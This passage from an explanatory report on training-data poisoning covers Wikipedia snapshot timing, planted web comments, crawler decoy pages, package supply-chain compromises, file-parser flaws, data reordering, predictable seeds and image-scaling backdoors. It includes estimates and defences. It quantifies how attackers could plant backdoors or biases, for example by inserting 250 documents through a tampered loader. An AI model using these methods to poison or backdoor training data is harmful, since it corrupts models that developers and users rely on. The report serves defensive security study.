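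In 18 months of records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attack fails if the edit comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a moderator reverts it first. With the best compromise between the two, the team estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Someone who wanted 250 altered articles in one snapshot would then need:

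250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,800 edits

Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. Changing a few chosen articles is more realistic, and the attacker could repeat an edit after a moderator reverts it. The researchers did not edit Wikipedia, so these figures are estimates from its records.

In the same analysis of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. Estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Smaller Wikipedias also matter more to the models trained on them. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but newer English models such as Olmo 3 rely on it far less. Models for languages with little other text online still depend heavily on Wikipedia.

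The researchers proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit:

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, moderators made 50% of reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute one. Neither remedy would remove false edits too subtle for moderators to notice.

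### Wikipedia's snapshots since 2022

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, changed this process in January 2026. It stopped its mid-month snapshots and began publishing a new type of export alongside the old files (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The new exports draw on an internal table of current page versions that the foundation updates daily, so the 2022 timings may not apply to them. However, the file that contains only articles and a few related pages, a natural choice for a text dataset, still comes from the old system.

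Monthly snapshots give an attacker half as many chances as before, but they implement neither of the proposed remedies. A daily table can still pick up a false edit that a moderator is about to revert. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) explains that the new exports come with hashes. These let a user check that a file has not changed since the foundation made it, but the hash will still match if an article was already false when the file was made.

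A one-day delay might also catch less than the English figures suggest. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, found that only 55% of reverted edits across all the foundation's wikis were reverted within 48 hours and 62% within a week, while 13% lasted more than a year. These figures include harmless edits and Wikipedia's sister projects, so they do not measure vandalism on English Wikipedia. But Carlini and colleagues assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes moderators look faster than they are.

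Developers can also screen edits themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies a revert-risk score with each article, a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the latest edit. It also supplies details about the editor, such as their edit count. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the foundation's partners.

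The scores are only useful if developers act on them, and the scores can be wrong. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify one cell of a table about the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted. A developer who rejected every edit with a high score would probably lose good edits too. When a developer does reject an edit, an older version of the article could be a reasonable substitute.

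### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker does not have to own a website or predict a snapshot to get text into a crawl. They can post comments on many sites and rely on some of them being collected. For a page picked at random, Graf and colleagues put the chance of success at 0.13%. Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies the chances that the page accepts comments, that the planted comment survives text extraction and that the page then passes all the filters:

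0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134

To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, an attacker would need to try about:

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of these pages have no comment system, so the attacker would only post on about 6,300 of them. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. If the same rate applies here, an attacker who used no accounts would have to check about 820,000 pages to make 6,300 posts, though software could automate the search.

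Whether a comment passes the filters seems to depend less on its wording than on the page it is on. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also rewrote planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. Deduplication made no difference either, because it compared whole documents and each comment was on a different page.

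Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This would stop most attempts to poison the data with gibberish, but an opinion in ordinary English would often get through. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase them. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents. A trigger attached to a harmful answer survived in 6.7%, although the answer itself survived in 70%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

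### What planted comments do to a model

To measure the effect of such opinions, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of brands: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Within each pair, every answer favoured the same brand, for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 questions and answers from each pair into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text from Dolma 3 and varied the share of planted tokens.

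The score for each test question compares the probability the model gave the answer with the probability it gave the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean that the model favored neither version. The table gives the average score over the three pairs when the planted text was written as a chat transcript.

| Model and stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
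|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Post-training, which here meant fine-tuning on clean example conversations, removed most of the bias from the largest model but much less from the smallest. Real comments rarely look like chat transcripts, so the team also tested the text without speaker labels. With 0.1% planted text, the unlabeled text raised the largest model's score by 18.2 percentage points after pretraining. After post-training, the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

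Even the smallest share in the table, 0.001%, represents a large number of comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or more than 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. If about 4% of posted comments survive into the finished training set, an attacker would have to post over 250,000. The experiments show that planted opinions can bias a pretrained model, but the effect on the larger models after post-training was small. They do not show that 250 comments would be enough to change a model's opinions.

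Graf and colleagues confirmed on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment system, that a posted comment reaches the extracted text. They tested only the Dolma 3 filters, and another developer's crawler and filters could let through more or fewer comments. A developer could reduce the risk by removing comments before extracting the text, but this would also remove useful discussions. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments with more suspicion.

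### Why advertisements failed

Advertisers can also put text on thousands of pages without asking each site's owner, but that text may not reach a web crawler. Graf and colleagues studied programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction selects when a visitor opens the page. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that start the auction. Of more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

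Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. This time most advertising slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website. Browsers isolate these frames for security, which also keeps the advertiser's words out of the page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers. About two thirds of that text was links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

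The result does not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a publisher inserts directly. These can appear in the page's text, but they are harder to use on thousands of sites because each publisher chooses or approves them.

### One archive behind many datasets

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, and all the documents in two other large open collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Its share of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens is lower, partly because academic PDFs are much longer than most web pages. The three collections therefore offer developers different filtered versions of much of the same material.

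A planted page can reach all of these datasets if Common Crawl captures it once. Each developer filters the data separately, which gives some protection, although DCLM and Dolma 3 both use Resiliparse to extract the text. Someone who could alter Common Crawl's stored archives would have even more influence, because they could change the archived copies of pages from websites they had no access to.

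The correct content of a web page is also hard to determine. Wikipedia has moderators and LAION-400M now has published hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with. They raise the idea of trusting information only if many different websites contain it. That would make buying a few domains less useful, but an attacker who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections could create the appearance of agreement.

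Sharing an archive also helps security, because everyone who downloads it should receive the same copy. Researchers can then examine that copy and tell each other what they find. If each developer crawled the web separately, a hostile site could send each of them a different page, and nobody would be able to compare the versions.

The supply of web data can also shrink without tampering, when websites shut out AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on C4, an older dataset made from Common Crawl. That research found that more than 28% of C4's most important and actively maintained sources closed completely to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, had chosen to block these crawlers. The sites that remain open make up a growing share of new crawls, so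 anyone who can publish on them has more influence over the data.

### Between the website and the crawler

A page can also change on its way to the crawler. If its address begins with "http" instead of "https", the connection is usually unencrypted, and whoever runs a network along the route can read the page and replace it. Carlini and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. With a list such as LAION-400M, a hash recorded when the list was made would reveal the change, but a crawler that visits a page for the first time has nothing to compare it with.

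Encryption prevents others from altering a page on its way to the crawler, as long as the crawler checks the website's certificate. Some crawling software lets users turn off this check to avoid losing pages with expired certificates, but turning it off makes it possible to alter encrypted pages too.

Residential proxy networks add another party to the route. Many websites block requests from data centres, so some companies send their crawlers' requests through ordinary home internet connections, which they rent from a proxy provider. Each request then seems to come from a different household. The provider can see which sites the crawler visits, block or delay its requests, and alter unencrypted pages. Even an honest provider affects the data through the location of its connections, because many websites show different content to visitors from different countries.

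These dangers are inferred from how the connections work, not from a known case of someone altering training data through an intercepted page or a proxy.

### Pages made for crawlers

A website can recognise many crawlers by the name they give, the network they come from or how fast they request pages. It can then send them different content from what human visitors see, so a person who checks the data by opening the same address in a browser will find nothing wrong.

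When site owners send crawlers different content from what visitors see, they mostly do it to protect themselves from crawlers that ignore their rules. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads suspected crawlers into AI-generated pages that ordinary visitors would not come across. Cloudflare says it bases these pages on scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Tarpits such as Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth.

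Poison Fountain, a campaign active in 2026, aims to damage the models themselves. It supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes, and website owners can pass this material on to crawlers. Zhang and colleagues found that 66.5% of its code samples had invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the public filters developed for StarCoder2, a family of code models, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mainly check a file's form and do not test whether its code is correct.

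At first, only 16.4% of tarpit pages survived the filters, but 91.9% survived after the researchers made a small change to the punctuation. The low initial rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the filters would stop someone who was trying to get past them.

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of three addresses that Reddit users had revealed and found 564 different documents, from both tarpits and Poison Fountain. In FineWeb, they found one Nepenthes page, captured in early 2025. Of the routes covered here, this is the only one with evidence of deliberately deceptive content in a released training dataset. The studies of expired domains, Wikipedia and comments show what an attacker could do, and Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through expired domains and found none.

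The finding does not show that any model has changed. The 564 documents are more than the 250 that planted a backdoor in laboratory models, but those 250 all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's mistakes vary, so they are more likely to make a model slightly worse than to give it one hidden behaviour. That kind of harm depends mainly on the share of bad data, and 564 documents are a tiny share of an archive with billions of pages. But the count covers only three known addresses, so the total could be much higher.

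A crawler that identifies itself is easy to deceive, because a site can recognize it and serve it decoy pages. A developer can disguise the crawler by routing its requests through residential proxies, but then depends on the proxy provider and may collect pages whose owners have refused permission. The developer could instead fetch a small sample of pages again from an ordinary browser on another network and compare the two copies. Differences would not prove an attack, since news pages and online shops change all the time, but a site that repeatedly gave the crawler entirely different text would be worth removing from the training data.

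## Can the software that loads and processes the data be turned against it?

A training pipeline can run an attacker's code if the developer installs a tampered package, opens a file built to exploit the program that reads it, or loads a dataset that comes with its own program. Attackers have repeatedly tampered with packages, including libraries from AI companies in spring 2026. In the cases below, the malicious code stole passwords and keys, and no victim reported altered training data. File-reading software has had severe flaws too, but there is little evidence that anyone has used them against a training pipeline.

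### How a package gets onto the machine

A package is a unit of reusable code that developers install from a public registry. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript, the main language of web pages, has one called npm. Anyone can open an account and publish a package under any unused name. Installing a package takes one command, and the package's code then runs with the permissions of whoever uses it. On a machine that cleans data, those permissions usually include reading and changing the data.

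Most packages need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. For example, a developer might install a text extractor that uses an HTML parser, which uses a small library for converting character codes. Someone who takes over the account that publishes the small library can use its next release to put their own code on the developer's machine. A large project can have hundreds of these indirect dependencies, and few developers read the code of any of them.

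By default, an installer usually picks the newest compatible version of a package. Developers can instead pin the package by specifying the exact version to install. A lock file also pins indirect dependencies, and it can record a cryptographic hash of each package so that the installer rejects a file with different contents. Pinning keeps out bad releases published later, but it does not protect someone who creates the lock file during an attack, and it keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the versions.

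### The PyTorch compromise of December 2022

PyTorch is a free library that many researchers and companies use to build and train models. Besides stable releases, the project publishes nightly builds with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own package index. In an attack known as dependency confusion, someone registered the same name on PyPI, the public index for Python packages, and uploaded a malicious version. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence, so according to PyTorch, people who used it to install a nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the malicious version.

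The malicious program started only when a user's code imported the Triton component, which PyTorch does not do by default. It then collected the computer's name, the username, environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out in encrypted domain name system (DNS) queries, which many networks let through. SSH keys let their holder log in to other machines, and environment variables often contain passwords for cloud storage, so a thief could have used either to reach a training set stored elsewhere.

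The security company Wiz (2022) reported that the uploader denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. The victims could not check this. The project replaced the package with one named pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Users of the stable releases were not affected. A lock file with the hash of the real torchtriton would have blocked the fake package, but people who install nightly builds generally want the newest versions rather than locked ones.

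### Attacks on packages in spring 2026

Attackers targeted PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training runs, on 30 April 2026. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that they took over the publisher's account and uploaded versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The added code gathered developers' credentials and published infected versions of other packages. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maker told users to replace every password and key, rebuild affected machines from a clean state and pin version 2.6.1.

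This library runs in the same program that feeds data to the model, so malicious code in it could have changed the data as well as stealing credentials, although the advisory mentions only theft.

Eleven days later, attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got the project's own release system to authenticate the malicious versions, so they did not need a lookalike name or a stolen password.

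TanStack prepares its releases with automated jobs on GitHub's servers. The security company Rapid7 describes a chain of three weaknesses. First, one of these jobs ran code from an outsider's proposed change with more trust than it should have had. Second, that code could plant files in a cache that the project's own jobs also used. Third, the attackers read a token from the memory of a running job. The token proves to npm that a release comes from TanStack, so the malicious versions appeared under a trusted identity and would have passed a check on who had published them.

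SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports that the same campaign hit more than 170 npm and PyPI packages that day. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole credentials from each machine and used them to infect every package they gave access to. The infected packages included the Python package of the French AI company Mistral AI, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026).

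The worm also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers got into a few internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took a limited set of credentials from them. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced these as a precaution and gave macOS users until 12 June to update their apps.

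OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no misuse of the stolen credentials. It did not discuss training data separately.

Another victim of the same attack, the software company Grafana Labs, later faced a ransom incident. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no sign that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users. Both companies suffered theft, but no known alteration.

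A compromised library for web pages can put training data at risk, because labelling websites and internal dashboards are web applications, and the engineers who build them often have access to stored data. A worm that collects every credential on an engineer's laptop can give attackers access to an AI company's data even if it was not designed to target AI companies.

### Why a short wait helps

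After an earlier attack on a different package, OpenAI had begun configuring its installers to block releases below a minimum age, but the two devices affected by the TanStack attack did not have this setting yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

The other cases suggest that waiting before installing new releases is a good defence. The fake torchtriton was on PyPI for about five days before the project found out, and Lightning AI published its warning on the day of the malicious releases, so a one-week wait would have kept out both. However, waiting works only if someone else installs the release sooner and notices the problem. It also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to make exceptions.

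### Files that exploit their readers

A program that opens a file has to interpret information inside it, such as the width of an image or the type of each column in a table. If the program does not check this information properly, a specially made file can make it run code. One common cause is unsafe deserialisation. Deserialising a file turns its stored bytes back into objects in memory. In some formats, the file specifies which objects the program creates, so if creating an object runs code, the file's author can choose what runs.

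Data pipelines face this danger because they open huge numbers of files from strangers. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for cleaning and filtering training data, had such a flaw in every version before 25.07. NVIDIA warned in *CVE-2025-23307* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, that a malicious file could let an attacker run code, steal information and tamper with data, and rated the severity 7.8 out of 10. The attack requires some access to the machine, which a file from the web might gain if the pipeline downloads it automatically. NVIDIA did not publish the type of file involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether an ordinary crawled document would be enough.

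Parquet, a format for large tables, is another obvious target because many published datasets use it. *CVE-2023-47248* (Pitrou, 2023) announced a critical flaw in PyArrow, a Python library that reads Parquet and related formats. In versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0, opening an untrusted file could run code chosen by the file's creator. Hugging Face's `datasets` library relies on PyArrow, so the flaw affected a very common way of loading training data.

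Parquet's Java software had a flaw that received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10. Apache Software Foundation's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) warns that a file's description of its own columns could make versions up to 1.15.0 execute code. The score assumes that the system accepts files from the internet and runs with high privileges. Security researchers at F5 Labs found the flaw fairly hard to trigger. It let an attacker create certain objects already available to the software, each with one piece of text as input, which is much less useful than being able to run any program. Severity scores are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could attack a particular pipeline.

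The discovery of a flaw also doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the NeMo Curator flaw in August 2025, a day after its publication, it recorded no exploitation. For the Java flaw, it recorded only a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the problem. Attackers could have exploited either flaw after these assessments.

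Decoders for images, sound and video carry the same risk. In September 2023 Google fixed a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in libwebp, a decoder for WebP images. Pillow, a popular Python library for opening images, included the same decoder. The known attacks targeted people's phones and browsers, but a pipeline that downloads images from the web and opens them with an old version of Pillow would have the same weakness.

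Labelling tools are also a risk, because they show untrusted text and images to annotators in a browser. If a tool puts a record's text into its web page without neutralising any code in it, that code runs in the browser of any annotator who opens the record. The code could then submit labels in the annotator's name, and those labels would look normal in the tool's log.

Developers can limit the damage by opening untrusted files on a machine that holds no credentials and cannot write to the finished dataset. An attacker who takes over that machine could still change the files passing through it, but not the data the developer had already processed.

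### Datasets that came with a program

For years, some datasets on Hugging Face contained a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the data, unpacked it and arranged it into records. When a user loaded one of these datasets with the `datasets` library, the library fetched the script and ran it. Because the library was designed to do this, an attacker didn't need to find a flaw in it. Anyone who uploaded a dataset, or later took over the uploader's account, could run code on the computers of the people who loaded it.

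Hugging Face removed the feature in stages. In late 2023, the library began to display a warning when a dataset contained custom code, with notice that users would soon have to agree to run it. From mid-2024, it ran a script only if the user set an option called `trust_remote_code`. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed both loading scripts and the option.

The consent step was a weak security measure. A user who needs the data has a strong reason to agree, and can copy the setting from an example without reading the script. Consent can also cover later versions of the script, unless the user pins the dataset to a particular revision. Without scripts, publishers have to supply plain data in formats such as Parquet, and the main remaining danger is flaws in the software that reads those files.

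Old versions of the library remain in use. Hugging Face advised Windows users who needed to decode sound or video to stay on an earlier version, because version 4.0 also switched to a new decoder that did not yet work on Windows. Those earlier versions could still run loading scripts if the user agreed.

### What hostile code could do to the records

The loader runs after the filters, so malicious code there could plant a backdoor directly. If a loader cut the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues into pieces of 8,192 tokens, as Olmo 3's does, there would be:

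260,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 32 million pieces

Malicious loading code could plant the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor by adding one to about every 127,000th piece of training data. It could do this in memory, just before the data reaches the model. The files on disk would still match their hashes, which they would not if someone had tampered with them directly.

Tampered code that drops records could be harder to notice than code that adds them. Ordinary filters already reject most pages, so a few more rejections on one subject would hardly stand out. If the code replaced each dropped record with a copy of another, the total number of records would stay the same. A developer could look for such changes by running a sample through a second, separately installed copy of the pipeline and comparing the results, but this would fail if both copies contained the same tampered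 package.

### Changing only the order

An attacker can also harm a model by changing the order of its training data, without adding, removing or editing any of it. Training usually processes examples in small groups, called batches, and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. Developers shuffle the data so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when an attacker controls that order.

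The effect comes from the way updates build on each other. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the error on two batches, measured at the starting parameters θ, and let η be the learning rate. After training on batch 1 and then batch 2, the parameters are approximately:

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

H₂ describes how the slope for batch 2 changes as the parameters move. The middle term is the same in either order, but the last term becomes η²H₁g₂ if batch 2 comes first, so the order affects the result. A single swap makes little difference, but an attacker who chooses the order of thousands of batches can make the differences add up.

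The attacker in these experiments could not see the model. Their code read the data during the first epoch (one full pass through the training set) and trained a smaller stand-in model on it. It then sorted the examples by how badly the stand-in did on them. The table shows each model's best test accuracy when the hardest examples came first. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, and AG News contains news articles sorted by subject.

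| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered, same batches every epoch | 79.7% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Whole batches reordered, new batches every epoch | 89.4% | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Examples sorted into different batches | 31.0% | 21.2% | 56.5% |

Reordering whole batches did little harm when each epoch used new batches, so most of the damage in the second row seems to come from reusing the same batches rather than from their order. Sorting individual examples was far more destructive, because each batch then contained only easy or only hard examples. The accuracies in the last row are from the first epoch, before the attack began. After the attack, the image models did little better than guessing.

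Anyone watching the run would notice such a collapse, but a short attack could be mistaken for bad luck. In one test, Shumailov and colleagues reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch and shuffled the data normally afterward. Accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100.

The researchers also planted a backdoor using only unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. The attacker first calculates how a batch of poisoned pictures would change the model. The attacker's code then tries random selections of normal pictures and picks the one that would change the model most like the poisoned batch. With a trigger pattern that covered the whole picture, the backdoor worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and at most 68% if they could not. Using real poisoned pictures worked over 99% of the time. A less conspicuous trigger made of white lines worked at best 34% of the time if the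 attacker could see the model and 18% if they could not, compared with about 10% for a model that nobody had attacked.

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that always outputs zero stops learning, so the team looked for examples that would push units toward that state and put those examples first. Reordering 100 of the 60,000 examples reduced accuracy after five epochs from 95.9% to 95.0%. Each result came from a single run, and moving 20 examples did slightly more harm than moving 50, so some of the difference could be chance.

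Adding data did much more damage than reordering it. When Li and colleagues mixed in 200 artificial pictures, all labelled as the same digit, accuracy fell to about 86–88% for most choices of digit, even though the training program shuffled the data. Someone who can already run code in the pipeline would probably do more damage by inserting records than by reordering them.

Training data order matters less for backdoors made from poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training, and less well when they all came at the beginning or the end. Normal shuffling already spreads them evenly, so an attacker would gain little by controlling the order.

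It is also unclear how well attacks that reorder training data would work against a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues trained small models for up to 200 epochs and used the first epoch to prepare the attack, whereas pretraining uses most documents only once or a few times. Code that could read the whole dataset in advance might rank the documents before training begins, but they did not test this.

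The code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage service or the program that fetches batches ahead of time, among other places. An attacker with write access to the folder where OLMo-core keeps the shuffled order of the training data might also be able to change that order without changing the data itself.

### Random numbers as a way in

Computers shuffle data with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so someone who knows the seed can predict the order of the data. An attacker who can choose the seed or replace the generator can influence that order. The generator also sets a model's starting parameters and controls random changes to training pictures, such as cropping.

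Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how 13 machine-learning libraries and related tools handle randomness. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, which is good practice, but on 32-bit versions of Windows it uses the clock. Keras, a library for building neural networks, uses the fixed text "global_seed" unless the user chooses something else. As far as the team knows, none of the 13 runs a full set of statistical tests on its generator.

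A predictable seed can also expose private data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, and the server may add random noise to the combined updates to hide what each person contributed. One tool that Prabhu and colleagues studied, TensorFlow Federated, takes the seed for this noise from the server's clock. If a participant can work out when the server started to within ten seconds, and the clock counts in millionths of a second, the number of possible seeds is:

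10 / 0.000001 = 10,000,000

An ordinary computer can try all of them. The participant could then subtract the noise and try to reconstruct other people's training data from the updates, without altering the training set.

The team's defence, RNGGuard, first searches a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. The user then loads RNGGuard before the library, and RNGGuard replaces unsafe functions in memory with versions that have a secure seed. In a second mode, it also tests the numbers during training and warns the user if they do not fit the expected pattern.

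To test RNGGuard, Prabhu and colleagues tampered with a PyTorch function that sets a model's starting parameters, so that it drew numbers from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct behaviour. The researchers did not measure how much the tampering would have harmed a model, and rely on earlier research, including that of Shumailov and colleagues, for evidence of harm.

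The secure functions lengthened one epoch of training a small image model from 15 to 22 seconds. When every random number was tested, the epoch took 132 seconds. In a separate test with privacy noise, checking only every tenth sequence reduced the time to 108 seconds, compared with 55 seconds without RNGGuard. The slowdown may be smaller for large language models, which need far more computing time for each random number they use.

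A generator with a seed that the attacker knows can pass every statistical test, because its numbers still look random. RNGGuard's tests also raise a warning when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a good generator would cause about one false alarm in every hundred tests. And since RNGGuard works by replacing functions in memory, malicious code in the same program could replace RNGGuard's functions the same way.

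Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A developer could, for example, record the seed and the order in which the model received the data, then recalculate the order from the seed on a separate machine. Any difference would show that something had interfered with the shuffle. The developer could also choose the seed only after fixing the dataset's contents, to stop anyone from preparing for a known order.

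## Can the filters and AI models that clean and generate data pass on a compromise?

A tool can pass on a compromise even when it contains no malicious code and works as its makers intended. Shrinking an image can reveal details that were invisible at full size. A filter can give false text a high score, and a model that writes training examples can pass on a preference or backdoor of its own. The evidence comes from experiments, not from known attacks on a developer.

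### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Image models usually accept pictures of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks larger pictures before training. Many shrinking methods calculate each new pixel from a few of the old ones and ignore the rest. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker changes only the pixels that the method uses, so the full-size picture looks almost the same but the shrunken copy can show a different image.

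Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a third of its width and height, so that each block of nine pixels becomes one. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that two widely used libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, in effect copy a single pixel from each block when the factor is an odd whole number. Here is a block of light grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), after an attacker has darkened the middle one:

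```
200  200  200
200   20  200
200  200  200
```

The program keeps the 20 and drops the other eight values, so the new pixel is nearly black. An attacker who sets the middle pixel of every block controls the whole shrunken picture while leaving eight ninths of the original untouched. When the program shrinks a picture by a factor of five, it keeps only one pixel in 25, and the changes are harder to see. The attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

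Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide a backdoor in the CIFAR-10 photographs. They put a black square in the corner of some training pictures and gave those pictures the label they wanted the model to produce. With 5% of the training data changed, the model gave that label to almost every test picture that had the square. Hiding the square so that it appeared only after the training pictures were shrunk did not reduce the success rate.

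They also hid a faint picture of a dog in photographs of cats, to teach the model to classify that dog as a cat. A reviewer who opened one of these files would see a correctly labelled cat.

The known defence is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block. For the block above, it gives:

(8 × 200 + 20) / 9 = 180

That is still light grey. To make the new pixel dark, the attacker would have to darken most of the block, which people would notice. Area scaling is slower than the vulnerable methods, and it does not alert the developer to tampering.

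Detection can fill that gap. Quiring and colleagues detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When attacks changed only a small area, searching for the regular pattern left by the altered pixels detected 90% of them, and methods that examine the pixels directly detected at least three quarters. Attackers who knew about the pattern search could evade it, but the direct methods still worked. Developers could also have reviewers look at the shrunken copies, since the model trains on those.

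### What a quality classifier measures

Olmo 3's quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles other text and cannot check whether the page is true. Classifiers made with fastText in effect learn a number for each word and short sequence of words, average these numbers over the page and convert the average into a probability. Anyone who can add text to a page can therefore shift its score.

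For illustration, suppose a page of 200 words has an average of −0.5 and needs an average above zero to pass. Its owner adds 100 words that average 2:

(200 × −0.5 + 100 × 2) / 300 ≈ 0.33

The page now passes with its original 200 words unchanged. Someone who posts a comment on another person's page can shift the average less, because most of it comes from the rest of the page. That may be why rewriting planted comments made little difference in Graf and colleagues' tests.

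A high quality score can also increase the number of times a poisoned page appears in the training data. Ai2 repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in Olmo 3's final mix, so 36 poisoned pages with top scores could appear 250 times in total. It is uncertain whether seven copies of one poisoned document would plant a backdoor as effectively as seven different ones.

Other selection tools pick examples that are difficult for existing models, because these seem to teach a new model the most. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) warn in *Large Language Model Supply Chain* that attackers could put backdoors in such examples so that the tools select them. They also argue that simple cleaning rules are easy to get past and that attackers can cause automatic labelling tools to give wrong labels. They ran no experiments, but faulty code from Poison Fountain passed StarCoder2's filters almost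 as often as real code, which supports their point about rules.

### Language models as judges

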